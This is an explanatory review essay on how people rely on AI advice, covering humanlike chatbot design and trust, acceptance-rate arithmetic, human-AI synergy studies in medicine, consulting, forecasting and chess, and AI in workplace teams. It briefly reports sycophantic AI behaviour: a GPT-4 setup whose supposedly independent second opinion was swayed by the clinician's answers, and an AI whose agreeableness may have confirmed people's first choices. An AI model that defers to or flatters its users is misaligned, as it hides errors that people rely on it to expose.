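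*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on that advice correctly. Counting how often participants agree with the AI, as eight of the experiments did, has a similar weakness, because the count rises whether people accept more good advice or more bad advice.

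Two rates keep these apart:

- r = P(accept | AI right), the share of the AI's right answers that a person accepts
- s = P(reject | AI wrong), the share of its wrong answers that a person rejects

Someone who relies on the AI perfectly has r = 1 and s = 1. The rate of underreliance is 1 − r, and the rate of overreliance is 1 − s.

Suppose a developer gives an assistant a name and a warmer manner, and someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with the original version and 100 with the new one. Each version is right 70 times and wrong 30 times. The figures below are invented.

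| | Plain version | Humanlike version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 70 | 56 (r = 0.80) | 63 (r = 0.90) |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 30 | 18 (s = 0.60) | 6 (s = 0.20) |
| All answers accepted | 68 | 87 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 69 |

The person makes better use of the AI's right answers, but they now accept 24 wrong answers instead of 12 and make five fewer correct decisions overall. A researcher who counted accepted answers would conclude that trust had risen sharply.

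If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the share of correct decisions is p × r + (1 − p) × s. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the same change in r and s would raise correct decisions from 78 to 83 out of 100. So whether accepting more of the AI's answers does harm depends on how accurate the AI is and on how serious the mistakes are, which the formula leaves out.

The sum r + s measures how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones. It equals 1 for someone who accepts every answer and for someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each one. In the table the sum falls from 1.4 to 1.1, so the person has become worse at telling right from wrong answers, as well as more willing to accept answers. A humanlike manner could in principle cause either change without the other.

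Even r and s can be misleading, because people who agree with the AI might have reached the same answer, right or wrong, without it. To allow for this, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants decide alone, then see the AI's advice and choose whether to change their answer.

### A trust game in six countries

The largest experiment on humanlike design discussed here measured stated trust and trust shown in behaviour, but not r or s. After their ten-country survey, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 2,400 new participants, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They told all the participants that they were talking to a language model, and varied the model's behaviour in two ways, making four versions.

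The first factor was the chatbot's appearance and delivery. The more humanlike version had a human emoji, a local name (Alex in English), informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The less humanlike version had a robot emoji and gave quick, uniform, neutral replies. The second factor was its social behaviour. The more sociable version expressed empathy and warmth, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The less sociable version kept to facts and the task.

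On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot with both sets of humanlike features 0.386 points more humanlike than the version with neither (95 per cent confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Appearance and delivery alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence did not change detectably.

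To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot could return any number of them, so someone who sent all 100 could finish with 300 or none. People sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.2. Stated trust did not rise significantly either.

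Participants sent more messages to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. The chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had instructed it to, so each side may have been responding to the length of the other's messages. A company that judged the design by usage would count this as a success, even though it did not increase people's trust in the chatbot.

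This is strong evidence against a general effect on generosity towards a chatbot, but the game is a poor test of whether people believe what a chatbot tells them. The researchers told participants that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, which is a good reason to send it little, however friendly it sounds. Someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose has a different problem, because the chatbot gains nothing from a wrong answer but the user may not be able to spot one.

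The averages also don't show differences between countries. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' estimates, the version with both sets of features seemed significantly more humanlike to people in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Yet they write in their abstract that more humanlike design reliably increased anthropomorphism in all the sampled countries.

In Brazil, humanlike design led people to report more trust, write more, be keener to use the chatbot again and be more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, people who got the humanlike appearance and delivery without the extra sociability reported less trust, were less keen to use the chatbot again and were less inclined to see it as a friend. This casts some doubt on the common idea that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects make people there more welcoming to humanlike machines.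 Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that familiarity with such machines may instead make people quicker to notice when the machines seem inauthentic.

Neither result is secure. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations but not smaller ones. Comparing three humanlike versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries takes 108 tests, and about five of them would look significant at the usual threshold even if the design had no effect anywhere. The researchers call the country results exploratory.

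### Why a correlation with trust is not enough

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, over 90 per cent of them in the United States, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a human photograph or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a friendly or procedural writing style. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations, received a recommendation, and rated the adviser and the risk of following its advice, but did not invest any money.

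The writing style had the clearest effect on how humanlike the adviser seemed, with ratings of 4.00 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale. The photograph had a smaller, borderline effect, and the name had none. None of the features detectably changed trust in the adviser's competence (cognitive trust) or in its warmth and goodwill (affective trust).

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anthropomorphism increases trust. They base this on the finding that people who rated the adviser as more humanlike also tended to trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. They argue that the same design strikes people differently, so each person's impression of it should predict trust better than the design does.

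That argument loses the benefit of random assignment because it relies on participants' impressions. A computer randomly assigned the photographs, names and writing styles, so the groups should have been alike in other respects, but it did not assign the impressions. Of two people who both met David, one may like chatbots and rate everything highly, while the other dislikes them and rates everything low. Together they produce a correlation between humanlikeness and trust, although they saw the same design. Trust could also affect the impressions, if people who find advice sound then see the adviser as more of a person.

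The lack of an effect on trust does not settle the matter either, because with around 157 people for each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a small one. The fully humanlike adviser, a friendly "David", scored 0.57 points higher for humanlikeness than the fully machinelike one, a numbered bot. If the correlation between humanlikeness and trust were entirely causal, that difference would raise affective trust by about 0.23 points and cognitive trust by about 0.12, on seven-point scales. This is the assumption most favourable to the claim, and even then the humanlike design would have had only a small effect on trust.

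Reani and colleagues report that anthropomorphism lowers perceived risk by raising cognitive trust. Across the whole sample, however, people who found the adviser more humanlike saw slightly more risk in its advice (a correlation of 0.10). The statistical model separates a path through cognitive trust, which lowers perceived risk, from other paths that may raise it, and the estimate for each path depends on the model being correct. The link between humanlikeness and trust was somewhat weaker among people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about finance. Novices may therefore be more susceptible to the influence of humanlike design, but this evidence is also correlational and relies on self-rated knowledge.

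### Warmth when the answers are wrong

Testing whether a humanlike manner causes overreliance requires a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. For example, when the question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, some participants saw the right answer, the Champawat tigress, and others saw the Anopheles mosquito. The study compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the subject further. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

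The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were roughly twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (p = 0.030). The odds of agreeing with a right answer also nearly doubled, though that result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The researchers present warmth as a cause of overreliance based on the first result, but the two effects are almost the same size, and the fact that only one passed the threshold does not show that they differ.

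In the fitted models, warmth raised r from about 0.75 to 0.85 and lowered s from about 0.65 to 0.47 for an average participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong. These are rough figures from a small sample. They suggest that warmth mainly made people more willing to accept whatever the chatbot told them, but it is uncertain whether people also became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

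Overall accuracy did not change detectably. The chatbot was right half the time, so gains on its right answers could offset losses on its wrong ones. Each question also had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. A real assistant is usually right more than half the time, so accepting its answers more readily would be more useful on average, but people would find the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

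Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots checked less and agreed more, including with wrong answers. Being one standard deviation more trusting than average was associated with about the same increase in the likelihood of accepting a wrong answer as being given the warm chatbot. Users' existing trust in chatbots may therefore matter as much as how warm the chatbot is.

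The same researchers found no such effect of warmth in a task without right answers. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the United Kingdom about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an AI assistant instructed to argue against the experts' assessment, and decided again. All versions of the assistant used the same arguments. Some added praise and emojis, some explained them through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and some did both.

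Between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. The assistant's manner made no detectable difference to these decisions, but it did affect confidence in the experts, which the plain assistant lowered most. When the assistant had only warmth or only personal context, confidence fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. When it had both, confidence fell about as much as with the plain assistant.

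The large share of people who changed their minds does not establish overreliance. Neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer, so nobody can calculate r or s. Every argument in the conversation also pointed in one direction, and the assistant ended each answer by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget. The study had no comparison group that read the same arguments in a leaflet or heard them from a second expert, and such a group might have switched just as often. Yazan and colleagues did find a clear mismatch between trust and behaviour, because participants who reported knowing more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it.

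Adding humanlike features one at a time may also backfire. In Harborview, references to a person's hobbies made the assistant less persuasive when it was neutral but not when it was warm. In the finance experiment, an adviser with a human name and photograph but machinelike writing seemed no more human than a fully machinelike one. The Japanese participants who reacted badly had used a chatbot with a human name and an uneven rhythm but a strictly factual manner. Perhaps people dislike humanlike features when the rest of the conversation doesn't match them. None of these experiments was designed to test that explanation, and the Japanese result may be due to chance.

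### Voice and security

Text lacks a voice, which may be the most humanlike feature of products such as Siri and Alexa. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes how Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his colleagues analysed survey data from 277 voice assistant users. People who perceived more humanlike qualities in their assistant enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities had no direct link with lower perceived risk, so the two seem to be connected through enjoyment.

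Chen argues that people use their feelings as a shortcut when they cannot see how a system works. Someone who feels comfortable talking to a speaker in the kitchen may give little thought to where the recordings go. But the headline implies cause and effect, which the survey did not show. Worrying about being recorded may make people enjoy the assistant less, and the most worried people may never have bought one. The survey also measured how risky people thought their assistant was, but not whether they shared more private information with it or changed its settings. Lower perceived risk counts as misplaced trust only if the real risk is higher than people think.

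### Which version of the claim survives

Humanlike design does not seem to make people in general trust AI more, at least in short text conversations. In six countries, the most humanlike chatbot received no more money than the plainest one, and people did not trust David the financial adviser detectably more than a numbered bot. The result may be different for robots. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which people consistently trusted robots more when they were more humanlike.

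There is some evidence that a warm manner in particular can make people more willing to accept an answer, even a wrong one. This evidence comes mainly from one experiment with 199 people, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. The harm would be greater if warmth also made the answers worse, as it did when Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained language models to sound warmer. Users would then receive more wrong answers (lower p) and reject fewer of them (lower s).

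There is less evidence about who is most at risk. So far it points to Brazilian participants, people with little financial knowledge and people who already trust chatbots, but only the Brazilian result comes from comparing groups given different designs. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say children, older adults and lonely people need separate study. Their participants chatted about subjects where misplaced trust does little harm, and the researchers caution that results could differ for medical advice, financial guidance or support in a crisis.

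Short conversations also cannot show how trust changes over time. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) raises the possibility that anthropomorphism increases "trust resilience", the ability of trust to survive failures that would otherwise break it. A user might forgive a friendly assistant for booking the wrong flight, as they would forgive a colleague, and go on accepting its bookings without checking them. To test this, researchers would have to follow people through weeks of use that included real mistakes, and compare r and s before and after each mistake.

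## When do a person and an AI decide better together than either alone?

A hospital that gives its doctors an AI can judge the result by two standards. Augmentation means that the doctors diagnose better with the AI than without it. Synergy means that the doctors and the AI together diagnose better than either does alone. If the doctors alone diagnose 75 per cent of cases correctly, the AI alone 90 per cent and the two together 85 per cent, the hospital has augmentation without synergy, and would get more accurate diagnoses by letting the AI decide alone.

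Augmentation is still the right standard where law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision. But people who recommend human-AI teams usually mean synergy, since an organisation could otherwise use the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

### The arithmetic of checking an AI's answers

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a, while a person accepts a share r of its right answers and rejects a share s of its wrong ones. The pair is right whenever the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so its accuracy is, as before,

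a·r + (1 − a)·s

The AI alone scores a, which equals a·r + a·(1 − r). Taking a·r from both sides shows that the pair beats the AI only if

(1 − a)·s > a·(1 − r)

The left side is the errors the person catches, and the right side is the good answers the person rejects, so more than half of the person's rejections have to be correct.

If a = 0.9, r = 0.9 and s = 0.4, the AI gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and the person accepts 81 of those answers and rejects 9. The person also rejects 4 of the AI's 10 wrong answers, so only 4 of their 13 rejections are correct. The pair scores 85, five fewer than the AI alone.

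This person can tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent, since they reject wrong answers four times as often as right ones. They still make the results worse, because the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so rejecting even a small share of the right answers outweighs the errors they catch. A more accurate AI makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. The table keeps r at 0.9 and s at 0.4 and changes only the AI's accuracy.

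| AI alone | Person and AI together | Share of right answers the person could reject and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 26.7% |
| 70% | 75% | 17.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 85% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 89.5% | 0.4% |

The figures in the middle column increase with each row. A hospital that only compared its doctors' results from year to year would see steady progress, but would not notice that the doctors no longer outperformed the AI once the AI reached 80 per cent.

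Real people would not keep r and s fixed. Someone who learns that an AI is nearly always right will probably accept more of its answers, which brings the pair closer to the AI's own score but also lets more of its errors through. Checking can also help when some mistakes are worse than others. In the worked example, the person catches four errors and introduces nine, so checking is worthwhile only if a caught error matters more than 2.25 times as much as an introduced one. That could easily hold in radiology, where a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second scan. The condition is stricter for questions with more than two possible answers, because the person must then find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one.

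### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many tested several arrangements, so the experiments yielded 370 effect sizes. The researchers expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

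On average, the experiments found augmentation, meaning that people with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did not find synergy, because people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines opposite results. Combining people and AI beat either alone when people were better at the start (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single paper, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy.

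| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI misidentified 27 of every 100 bird photographs. To get 90 right, people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors, even if they accepted all 73 of the AI's right answers. With the reviews, people rejected more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

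In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation may account for part of the reversal. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who is better than the AI can ignore it and do no worse than they would alone, so even a little good advice from it can improve their results. A person who is worse than the AI has to defer to it almost every time just to match it. Malone's explanation implies that employers should train people to judge the AI's answers, while the simpler one implies that they should stop giving the final decision to whichever of the two is worse at the task.

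The kind of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when the task was to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27). They did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work does better because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

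Designers often try to help people decide by showing an explanation of the AI's answer or the AI's confidence level. Neither made a significant difference to how much better the pair did than the person alone (augmentation) or than the better of the two alone (synergy). An explanation helps people check the AI's answer only if it is more convincing when the answer is right than when it is wrong. If it is equally convincing in both cases, people accept more of the AI's right answers but also catch fewer of its mistakes.

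The experiments may also have given people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of them left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Experiments that gave this feedback showed somewhat higher synergy, though the evidence is tentative. A treasurer who never learns which of the AI's estimates were wrong has little basis for judging the next one.

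### Newer models

The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of them used AI that classified or predicted things and could not hold a conversation. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents search for papers, extract the numbers and combine them, and they repeat the process as new studies appear. By late October 2026 the collection held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

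The pattern hardly changed with generative AI. People using it did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Excluding the outlying experiments reduced this loss to −0.20, but it remained significant. Only 171 of the effect sizes, under 9 per cent, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so we cannot tell from the great majority of this research whether the person improved on the AI's own performance.

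Experiments that divided the work between person and AI had better results on both standards. Explanations, which had made no difference in the earlier analysis, were associated with greater augmentation in this one. This could happen without people checking the AI's answers any better, because when an AI is stronger than the person using it, anything that persuades the person to accept more of its answers will raise their score. The researchers also tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in further ways, so these findings need further testing.

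Medicine has some of the clearest individual trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one from 2024 in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with only the usual reference works. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians got almost no measurable benefit from a model that did much better than they did. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

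Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve joint decisions by changing how the clinician and the AI worked together. They set up a version of GPT-4 to make its own assessment of a case, then list and comment on where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Of the seventy clinicians who took part, some wrote their own answers before consulting the AI, which raised their average score from 75 to 82 per cent. Others had the AI from the start and scored 85 per cent.

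That is a much larger gain than in the earlier trial, but it is still augmentation. The AI alone scored 90 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 87 per cent according to its results section. Both figures are higher than the clinicians' scores with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's answers for this baseline. They wanted the model to give an independent second opinion, so they instructed it to analyse each case before considering the clinician's view, but the transcripts suggested that the clinician's answers were influencing its analysis. That influence would make the model less likely to expose the clinician's mistakes.

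*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria by June 2025. In the two that measured overall diagnostic and management scores, clinicians with AI scored on average about 5 percentage points higher than clinicians alone. A hospital could not plan around that average, because the researchers would predict anything from 32 points worse to 41 points better in a new setting. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results.

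### Conversation instead of a verdict

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) did find synergy in data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent. People working with GPT-4o did better than either, with an estimated gain of 24 percentage points over people alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored only 39 per cent alone but still raised people's scores by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, where copying its answer would not have helped.

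Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to older experiments in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer with an explanation but could not reply to the AI. In those experiments, the gains came almost entirely from people accepting the AI's right answers. On every question the AI got wrong, people with AI did worse than those without it.

The contrast points to a limit of the formula, which assumes that the AI gives one answer and the person accepts or rejects it. In a conversation, the AI can revise its answer. A person who notices that the model has misread a physics problem can say so and get a better solution, which in effect raises a. This may be why the conversations worked, but the two sets of experiments also used different questions, AI systems and people.

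GPT-4o's score also left plenty of room for improvement. With an AI that is right 71 per cent of the time, even the person in the worked example, who can only accept or reject its answers, would bring the pair to 75.5 per cent. The GPT-4o result is good evidence that synergy is possible with a language model of middling accuracy on the task, but a hospital could not use it to predict what would happen with an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time.

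The same data suggest that working well with an AI is partly a separate skill. People who were good at the questions alone tended to be good with the AI as well, but Riedl and Weidmann's highest estimate of the correlation was 0.64, which allows for many exceptions. They also scored each person's messages for signs of attention to what information the AI had or needed. People with higher scores did better with the AI but no better alone. An employer who chooses AI users by how well they work alone may therefore overlook some of the people who would use it best.

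### Not knowing where the AI fails

So far the AI's accuracy, a, has been a single number that the person might know. In practice it varies from task to task, often in ways people don't expect. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary of what AI can do well the "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

Their experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group first circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in 2026. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises it. The researchers randomly gave the consultants no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants worked on a new product, coming up with ideas, analysing a market and writing persuasively. Those with AI completed 12.2 per cent more of the subtasks,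 worked about 25 per cent faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32 per cent higher. Consultants who scored in the lower half of an initial assessment improved by 31 per cent, and those in the upper half by 11 per cent.

The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this case so that the AI would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but remarks in the interview notes changed how its figures should be read, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the materials.

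| Consultants | Right answer on the brand case |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| With GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting | 60% |

The consultants with GPT-4 did better on this case than the AI would have done alone, but probably worse than they would have done without it. The introduction to prompting did not prevent this and may have lowered their performance further, though the difference between the two AI groups was only borderline statistically significant.

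The researchers also asked graders who did not know the right answer to rate how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Recommendations written with AI scored higher, even among those that reached the wrong conclusion. A chief executive could not have spotted the bad advice from the quality of the writing, and might well have preferred it.

Harvard Business School attributes the failures to overreliance, which fits the results. Because the researchers chose a case that the AI would get wrong, the drop in accuracy does not show how often consultants meet such cases in ordinary work. The gains on the product task are relative to consultants who had no AI, so they demonstrate augmentation, but GPT-4 alone might have done as well or better on some of the subtasks.

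### Averaging instead of choosing

A person can combine an AI's forecast with their own instead of accepting or rejecting it. If a charity's treasurer forecasts £40,000 in donations and the AI forecasts £50,000, the charity can plan for something in between. Averaging the forecasts can be more accurate than relying on either alone, even when one forecaster is clearly worse, provided that their mistakes differ.

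Suppose neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low. The AI's typical error is σ₁, the person's is the larger σ₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the person's forecast gets weight w, the expected squared error of the average is

(1 − w)²·σ₁² + 2w(1 − w)·ρ·σ₁·σ₂ + w²·σ₂²

Giving the person's forecast a little weight reduces the combined error only if the correlation between the two errors is lower than the AI's typical error divided by the person's. If the typical errors are 10 for the AI and 20 for the person, the person can help when the correlation is below 0.5. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the person is 20 per cent, which reduces the typical error from 10 to 8.9. Weighting both forecasts equally would raise it to 11.2, which is worse than using the AI alone.

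*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about groups of forecasters. A weaker member whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who repeats what they already say. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives an example with the AI as the weaker party. Its system, which performed about as well as expert human forecasters on a standard set of questions, was less accurate than the consensus in busy prediction markets, where people bet on events. Its forecasts still contained information that the consensus lacked.

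Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found no such benefit. They had language models and people predict which of 30 technology projects, all still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise more. The people were 346 managers and three investors with business degrees. Perfect predictions would have a rank correlation of 1 with the final totals. The people scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put about 79 per cent of pairs of projects in the right order, against roughly 60 per cent for the best person. No combination of people and AI did better than that model.

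This was a demanding comparison, because nobody knew which model would perform best until the projects had closed. A company that has to choose a model in advance might still gain by averaging several forecasts. The people also had exactly the same information as the models. That made the contest fair, but it ruled out extra information, one of the main reasons a person's errors might differ from a model's.

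### Chess, and what is left for people to add

Chess is the best-known case of synergy between people and computers, and the one in which computers have had the longest to improve. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted people and computers in any combination. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the computer had mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer. Such teams became known as centaurs, and business and technology writers often cited them as a model for working with AI.

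Chess programs in 2005 had weaknesses that a person could learn. For example, they evaluated blocked positions poorly when the right plan took many moves to work. Cramton and Stephen could compare several programs and have them analyse the important moves more deeply. Programs are now far stronger than any human player, and those weaknesses have mostly gone. In correspondence chess, where the main international federation lets players use programs and take days over a move, most games at the top level now end in draws.

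Tournament results cannot establish whether or when people stopped adding anything, because the teams also differed in their computers and preparation time. But the history fits the arithmetic. If a machine is right 99 per cent of the time and a person catches 40 per cent of its errors, the person can overrule only about 4 in every 1,000 of its right answers before the team does worse than the machine alone. When the two estimates are averaged, the person's contribution also shrinks as the machine improves, though more gradually. If the person's typical error is five times the AI's and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the person is about 4 per cent, and it reduces the error by only 2 per cent. Synergy that depends on catching a machine's mistakes is likely to be temporary wherever the machine keeps improving.

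The usual reply is that chess is a poor model for most work, because its rules fix the goal and everything relevant is on the board. Csaszar and colleagues draw this contrast themselves. They expect that if good predictions become cheap, companies will compete on other things, including private data and how they frame problems. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study of next-day sales forecasts at a bakery, in which the most accurate forecasts did not necessarily lead to the best business results. A baker might sensibly make more bread than forecast, because regular customers who find empty shelves may not come back.

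This reply is right that the formula assumes somebody has already chosen the question and decided what counts as a right answer. But some of the things people are supposed to add will last longer than others. Context is information, so a treasurer who knows that one of the charity's large donors is about to leave has an advantage over the AI only until someone tells it or gives it access to the relevant emails. Choosing which problem to work on is a skill, and AI agents that start tasks without being asked already do some of this. Goals are different because the committee runs the charity, so it is for the committee to decide whether to hire a second caseworker or build up the reserves, however accurate the AI becomes.

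This favours having people set the aims and supply what only they know early on, then overrule the AI only where they have a specific reason to think it is wrong. It does not make the treasurer a better judge of the AI's arithmetic.

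## What changes when an AI joins a working team?

Most experiments on joint decisions pair one person with one AI and score their answers. People at work usually also depend on colleagues to share out tasks, pass on what they know and notice when someone needs help. An AI could improve what such a team produces while damaging relations between its members. The evidence on output is stronger than that on relations, partly because researchers can collect and grade a team's output in a day.

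### One person with an AI against two people

Between May and July 2024, staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real problems in baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care in one-day online workshops. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 of them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI. The working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) reported 776, the number who also completed the surveys. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side, like the company's own early-stage teams. The AI was a chat tool based on GPT-4, and the people given it had an hour's training in prompting it.

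Each person or pair thought of five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. On average, more than three experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10, without knowing who had used AI. The table shows, in standard deviations, how quality and positive emotions differed from those of people who worked alone without AI.

| Condition | Proposals | Quality | Average length | In the top tenth | Rise in positive emotions |
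|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 381 words | 5.8% | 0 |
| Pair | 115 | +0.24 | 412 words | 9.5% | +0.27 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 886 words | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 925 words | 15.0% | +0.64 |

Compared with working alone, having a human partner improved proposals by about 6 per cent, and having the AI improved them by about 10 per cent. For people who had the AI, adding a human partner barely changed average quality. Pairs also gained less from the AI than individuals did, and their gain of 0.15 standard deviations could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

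Pairs with AI produced the most proposals in the top tenth. They clearly beat people working alone without AI, but their leads over pairs without AI (p = 0.19) and individuals with AI (p = 0.06) were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. This makes the result less secure as evidence for Dell'Acqua and colleagues' view that AI and teamwork together are especially good at producing exceptional ideas.

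Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as the others, so the graders may have rewarded detail or polish. The researchers reply that, among people without AI, longer proposals did not score higher. But those proposals averaged about 400 words, so they are weak evidence of how graders react to 900-word proposals. A better reply is that the AI had raised the quality of the five initial ideas before anyone wrote a full proposal.

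### Wider expertise and weaker selection

The graders also rated how technical each proposal was. Without AI, R&D staff working alone leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. People whose main job was not product development improved by 0.32 standard deviations when they worked alone with AI, about as much as experienced staff gained from a human partner. Without AI, two such people gained almost nothing from working together.

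Proposals from pairs without AI seemed to cluster at the technical and commercial ends, as if one partner had prevailed, while those from pairs with AI were more evenly balanced. This is weak evidence that the AI stopped one partner from dominating, because the researchers' statistic for detecting two clusters was 0.564 without AI, only slightly above the 0.556 that a completely flat distribution would score.

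The AI did not help people choose among their ideas. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would have succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The gap in quality between the best and worst ideas was about the same in every condition, so the AI had not made the choice harder by narrowing that gap. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI's tendency to agree may have confirmed people's first preference, or that people find it harder to judge ideas they did not think of themselves.

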